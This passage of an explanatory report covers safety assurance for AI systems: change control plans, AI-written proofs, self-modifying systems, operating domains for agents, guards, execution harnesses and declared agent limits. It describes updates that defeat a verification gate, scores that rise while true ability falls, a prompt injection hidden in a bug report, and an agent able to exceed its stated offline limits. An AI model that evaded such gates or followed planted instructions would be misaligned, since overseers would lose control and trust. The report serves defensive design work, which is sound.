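Regulators face the same burden when a company updates an approved product. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

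A similar plan for the delivery robot might let the company retrain its obstacle detector whenever it has new images, as long as each version still detects every test obstacle at 25 m. The company would have to apply again for a new braking system.

The manufacturer still has to do the validation, so the plan mainly avoids the delay of a second review. It works best when the company can predict its own changes. It can't cover the scooters, because they are a change in the street rather than in the detector. A detector that passes the agreed tests may also still be worse at something the tests leave out.

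### Cheaper proofs and expensive measurements

Until recently, proofs about real software were so expensive that few companies could consider repeating them. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. In September, Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).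 That proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The comparison with seL4 is inexact because seL4's proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the library proofs show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the library proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. Still, the fall in cost is very large. AI suits this work because a small, trustworthy program rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

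Dalrymple and colleagues also expected costs to fall because people can reuse good specifications and verification methods for each new system, whereas they have to rerun a full set of tests every time. A company may soon be able to repeat its proofs after every software update, which would largely solve the problem of proofs going out of date.

But no program can detect a false measurement of scooter speeds by checking the proof. Someone has to observe the scooters, and that takes as long as it did before. Suppose responding to a change in the street takes 20 days of proving and 30 days of measuring. If AI reduces the proving to an hour, the total falls from 50 days to about 30, and faster proving can then save at most another hour.

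Proofs that are easy to produce can still reduce how much the company has to measure. It could prepare proofs for maximum speeds of 7, 10 and 15 m/s in advance, and then only have to find out which limit the scooters stay below. AI can also help to analyse sensor logs, but neither approach makes it easier to collect evidence about rare events.

### Systems that modify themselves

An AI system that rewrites its own software may need a new proof after every change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether safety will survive the next modification.

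The argument extends Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Whether a program keeps the same safety status after the next modification is then a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. The argument requires that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also requires a technical condition on programs that never produce any output.

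The theorem is about a single algorithm that must give the right answer for every possible program. It leaves open whether engineers can verify a particular modification, just as they were able to verify seL4 despite Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked, though perhaps only with enormous resources, and that the theorem doesn't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

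The paper also goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose the delivery robot rewrites its software every spring and autumn, alternating between a summer program and a winter program, and engineers have proved both safe. Its behaviour never stops changing, but the two proofs cover every future version once the engineers check that the rewriting rule turns each program into the other. They don't need to check what the rule would do to programs the robot never runs.

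*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows more concretely where a general check fails. It considers an automatic gate meant to accept every proposed update that is a real improvement and reject all others. An update can defeat any such gate by running a copy of the gate on its own code, then behaving badly if the copy accepts and well if it rejects. Adding randomness doesn't help, and keeping the gate secret only makes a bad update harder to construct. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

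But a gate that is allowed to reject good updates can avoid accepting bad ones. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts an update only with a valid proof that it is an improvement. This gate will reject infinitely many real improvements, which is tolerable if the aim is safety. The same approach would work for a delivery robot if each new version were accepted only with a proof that it still stops in time. A company can also limit the system to a list of permitted changes, much as the FDA's plans do, and prove in advance that none of them breaks the guarantee.

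Gumbau Mezquita points out that a modified system is uncertified if it starts acting before verification finishes. If verification takes six hours and the system starts using a new version every day without waiting, it runs uncertified for a quarter of the time. If it changes every five hours, it is always uncertified. Gumbau Mezquita proposes halting the system during each check, though this interrupts its work. Often the previous version could keep working instead, as with an ordinary update.

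Checking each change also isn't enough if the check is incomplete. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score always rises while the true score falls. For example, a system might be tested on ten tasks with a time limit. The first version can solve all ten, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast enough at one task but unable to solve one of the other slow ones. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

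The delivery robot could deteriorate in a similar way if the company compared each version only with the one before. Suppose the company accepts any update that adds no more than 0.5 m to the stopping distance. Nine such updates could increase it from 20.7 m to 25.2 m, beyond the sensors' range. The company can prevent this by checking every version against the fixed limit of 25 m.

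## Operating domains for general-purpose AI systems

The delivery robot has one job, and its makers can write its ODD in a table of seven rows. A large language model accepts any text and, as an agent, can use tools such as a web browser or a file editor to carry out whole tasks. It isn't obvious that such a system can have an ODD.

A single friction reading separates roads where the robot can stop in time from roads where it can't, but no comparable measurement separates safe requests from harmful ones. This is a bigger problem than the number of possible inputs, since friction can also take infinitely many values. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a request to rewrite a text, which may come from someone struggling with a foreign language or someone plagiarising. The words can be identical in both cases, so no program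 that looks only at the text can put one request inside the ODD and the other outside.

### Describing the use instead of the model

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes a separate risk assessment for each use of a model, based on an ODD with five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | end users, people whose data the model uses, human reviewers |
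| Vector (where harm can enter or spread) | sensors, training data, interfaces |
| Protected characteristics | age, race, disability |
| Assets | data, computing power, money |

Assessors go through the categories and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's entries describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups, making it more likely to miss cancer on non-white skin.

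ISO's taxonomy for vehicles leads to conditions that a program can check, whereas Khlaaf's categories suggest where developers should look for problems. A company can exclude frost from a vehicle's ODD without wronging anyone, but a clinic can't reasonably exclude dark skin. Khlaaf's category is useful here because it prompts developers to find and fix the gap in the data.

Khlaaf compares this approach with type certification in aviation, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. She argues that, just as nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every domain, nobody should have to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task first. This seems right for a company that builds one product on a model. It helps less with the model itself, because passengers can't change what an airliner does, while a user may be able to switch a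 coding assistant to chemistry by typing a question.

She also claims that without an ODD, the number of possible applications makes the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start instead from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its access allows, and trace paths from these to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They also point out that AI systems can operate outside the contexts people prescribe for them.

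Khlaaf's claim therefore seems too strong for some risks. A model's ability to help someone write malware hardly depends on the purpose its developer declared. But a guarantee, which is much stronger than a rough band of probabilities, does need an operating domain.

### An ODD for a coding agent

Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to fix bugs in one repository, the store of code for the robots' route planner. With Khlaaf's categories, its ODD might look like this:

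| Category | Entry | Can software check it during operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | works only in the route planner's repository | yes |
| Application | fixes the reported bug and changes nothing else | not reliably |
| Users and agents | takes tasks only from five named engineers | yes |
| Users and agents | an engineer reads every change before it goes live | only that someone clicked "approve" |
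| Vector | reads bug reports, edits files on its own copy, runs tests | yes |
| Vector | bug reports contain no hidden instructions | not reliably |
| Protected characteristics | no neighbourhood gets worse service because of who lives there | no, only later from delivery records |
| Assets | no passwords, no internet access, at most $20 of computing per task | yes |

Software can check where the agent works, who gives it tasks, which tools it uses and how much it spends, but it can't reliably check what a text means or what a change is for. A second AI model could check each bug report for hidden instructions, but they might fool it too.

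The company can drop some of the entries it can't check. If the agent has no passwords and no internet access, a hidden instruction in a bug report to publish the company's passwords can't succeed, so the company no longer has to assume that bug reports are harmless, at least where passwords are concerned.

### Micro-ODDs and simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend as little as possible on machine learning, because nobody understands a trained network well enough to verify it. They surround the network with guards, conventional programs that check its actions and can override them, as in a Simplex design. This works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can measure the drone's position.

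A car is harder to guard because a program can only check that a manoeuvre avoids the objects the car has detected, and the car can miss an object or mispredict its path. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

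A guard without machine learning avoids this weakness but is crude, and may brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore give each of Koopman and colleagues' micro-ODDs its own backup guard. In traffic, the guard could be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On an open motorway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and slow the car when needed. A detector identifies which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard.

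Much less depends on learned perception in this design, because the detector only has to tell a few situations apart, such as a traffic jam and an open motorway, while the main system has to recognise everything on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without AI, though they haven't built such a system.

A wrong choice by the detector could still be dangerous. If the radar guard for traffic has a range of only 50 m, it can't protect a car at 31 m/s, which needs 98 m just to brake at a friction coefficient of 0.5. The detector also can't always choose the more cautious guard when the right choice is uncertain, because sudden braking is a hazard on a motorway.

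For products built on language models, they recommend guards that suit the task. If a model writes a schedule or a program, conventional software can often check the result, regardless of how the model produced it. The underlying model is harder to guard because its hazards depend on uses its developer can't foresee, so they recommend that the developer provide "hooks", points where the builder of an application can insert checks. The coding agent's company could use a hook to inspect every command before the agent runs it.

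Bloomfield and Rushby's view in July 2024 that language models mostly lack any model of the world now looks too pessimistic. The advice about hooks doesn't depend on that view, since even an excellent model may lack information about who is asking or why.

They consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at all tasks. A guard has to describe the situation in human terms, and such a system might represent the world quite differently. Protection would then have to come from aligning the system's goals with people's, which no ODD can do.

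### Closed domains and open ones

The commenter who called monitoring pointless, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, also criticises how people argue for guaranteed safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues. According to the same comment, on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, advocates discuss feasibility in terms of "well-understood closed domains", which exclude natural language. But they argue that the approach is important because current or near-future AI, much of which works in open domains, needs rigorous guarantees. The commenter concedes that the two claims often come from different people.

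Ammann's post had already narrowed the claim, recommending the approach for domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. The aim is to contain a powerful AI system while getting useful results from it. Each application might be narrow, but people could build many of them, and some could protect critical infrastructure against AI systems that lack safety guarantees.

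This reply removes the contradiction, but only by giving up many of the uses that worry people. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only where they could verify the results. That seems like the right question, but Ammann's post doesn't include an estimate.

### Restricting the use

One response is to keep AI in closed domains. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds gave two reasons to doubt that this would last. First, explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some tasks will still go to systems that nobody has verified. Second, a restriction to "tools" that only answer questions is unstable, because someone can turn such a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

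Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that this danger is why infrastructure needs "gatekeepers", which block any action that lacks a valid proof or permission. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make only sequences on an approved list, drawn up by something like a biosafety board. This is stricter than a ban on known pathogens because it would also block a newly designed virus, which wouldn't be on the list. But it would also delay harmless research until the board had reviewed each new sequence.

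A declared use binds only the company that declares it. If the delivery company restricts its agent to one repository, someone else can still use the same model to attack that repository. Omohundro's gatekeeper deals with this because it controls the machine no matter which AI system sends the request.

### Restricting the actions

A limit on actions can hold for every possible input. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and then deploys the new version. The harness is a program between the agent and its tools. If an attacker hides an instruction to deploy immediately in the bug report, the harness blocks the deployment because the earlier steps haven't happened.

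The harness uses a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which steps remove and add tokens. If an approval adds one token and a deployment removes one, the agent can't use the same approval twice. As with black-box Simplex, this holds no matter how the agent chooses its actions, so nobody needs to define which texts are safe.

But a permitted action can still do harm through its content. The harness doesn't stop a permitted call whose text contains a password. With one permitted edit, the coding agent could also change the route planner's friction limit from 0.5 to 0.3, and robots would then drive onto frosty streets at 12 m/s. The company could lock that file, or require the braking proof to pass against an unchanged specification before any edit goes live. In the second case, the coding agent's safety relies on the robot's older guarantee in a closed domain.

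Limiting a chatbot's actions doesn't solve the original problem, because a chatbot acts through the text it produces. The commenter who asked about valuable work also asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it, and that proof would still be needed for a chatbot with no tools.

Limits on actions are already common for agents with tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists credentials that give access only to the necessary systems, permissions for each tool, spending caps, isolated test environments and human approval for irreversible actions. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes on a user's computer, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Another survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), recommends allowing irreversible actions, such as deleting a database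 or sending money, only with human authorisation or a verifiable way to undo them. However, strict rules block harmless work, and approvals take time.

Rules that constrain agents can miss unsafe actions. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which users can write such rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

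### Accepting weaker assurance

Bensalem and colleagues settle for probabilities instead of proofs and divide the checks into three layers, according to when the information each needs becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, check on the people there and bring water if needed. Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the first layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second checks the current state of the building and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

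The ODD belongs to the second layer, so it describes the world in which the agent acts, while the first layer covers the text. This seems the best way to give such a system an ODD. Bensalem and colleagues include lighting and obstacles in the ODD, as they would be for a vehicle, along with social conditions such as privacy and rules about who may authorise what. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The coding agent might work on documentation for an hour between checkpoints, but for only five minutes on code that affects braking.

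They argue that no single layer can do all of this. But the third layer has little to do for an agent that only edits files, so the case for exactly three layers is stronger for robots.

If each of three layers works correctly on 99% of tasks, all three work correctly together on at least 97% of tasks, regardless of how their failures are related. If the true rate is 97% and tasks are independent, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is only about 5%. To raise that chance to 99%, each layer could fail at most about once in 30,000 tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing each layer on about 90,000 tasks without a failure.

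Weaker assurance is therefore reasonable where people can notice and undo a failure, as they usually can with a bad edit to a file. It is much less suitable for deleting the only copy of a database. The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues list these open problems: estimating the probabilities when an agent's runs aren't independent, keeping them valid as conditions drift, and extending them to several agents.

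### Stated and enforced limits

A company can specify any operating limit for an agent, but that limit may not match what the agent can do, as in Anthropic's tests that were supposed to be offline.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose a standard way to declare an agent's limits and test them. The declaration covers four things, and the draft gives a way to disprove each:

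| What the company declares | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| how independently the agent works | logs show that people approve its actions by reflex |
| its ODD | the agent carries on after leaving it |
| its permitted actions | its credentials allow other actions too |
| the controls that contain it | a control exists in the documents but not in the running system |

The draft adapts its levels of autonomy from several sources, including SAE International's vocabulary and a concept paper on AI from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. At the highest level, no person approves actions in advance, and software blocks any action outside the limits. A bank could first base its declaration on its own documents, then test it in its own environment, and finally have an independent assessor repeat the tests. The claim lapses if the agent operates outside its limits, and changes such as a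 new model or new tools can void it.

The second row of this table is the hardest to test for the coding agent. Comparing the agent's credentials with its permitted actions takes the company an afternoon. But the company has to stage tasks outside the agent's ODD to find out whether it stops when it meets one, and these tests have the same limits as staging exits for the robot.

This is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues write that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permissions, autonomy, context and containment in a testable form. They also report that the US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI.

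Some companies also have too many agents to declare one at a time. According to the draft, 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform, and the payments company Stripe has a platform that connects a single agent service to over a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues call the ODD of such a platform "open by construction", so one declaration for everything on it would be too broad to mean much.

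They propose a ceiling for the platform instead. It would limit how independently any agent on the platform can act and which data it can reach. Software would make actions outside a stated set unavailable, whereas a written policy would only forbid them. A single session that broke the ceiling would disprove the platform's claim and void the declarations of every agent that relies on it. The ceiling covers only containment, so an agent can stay below it and still do its job badly.
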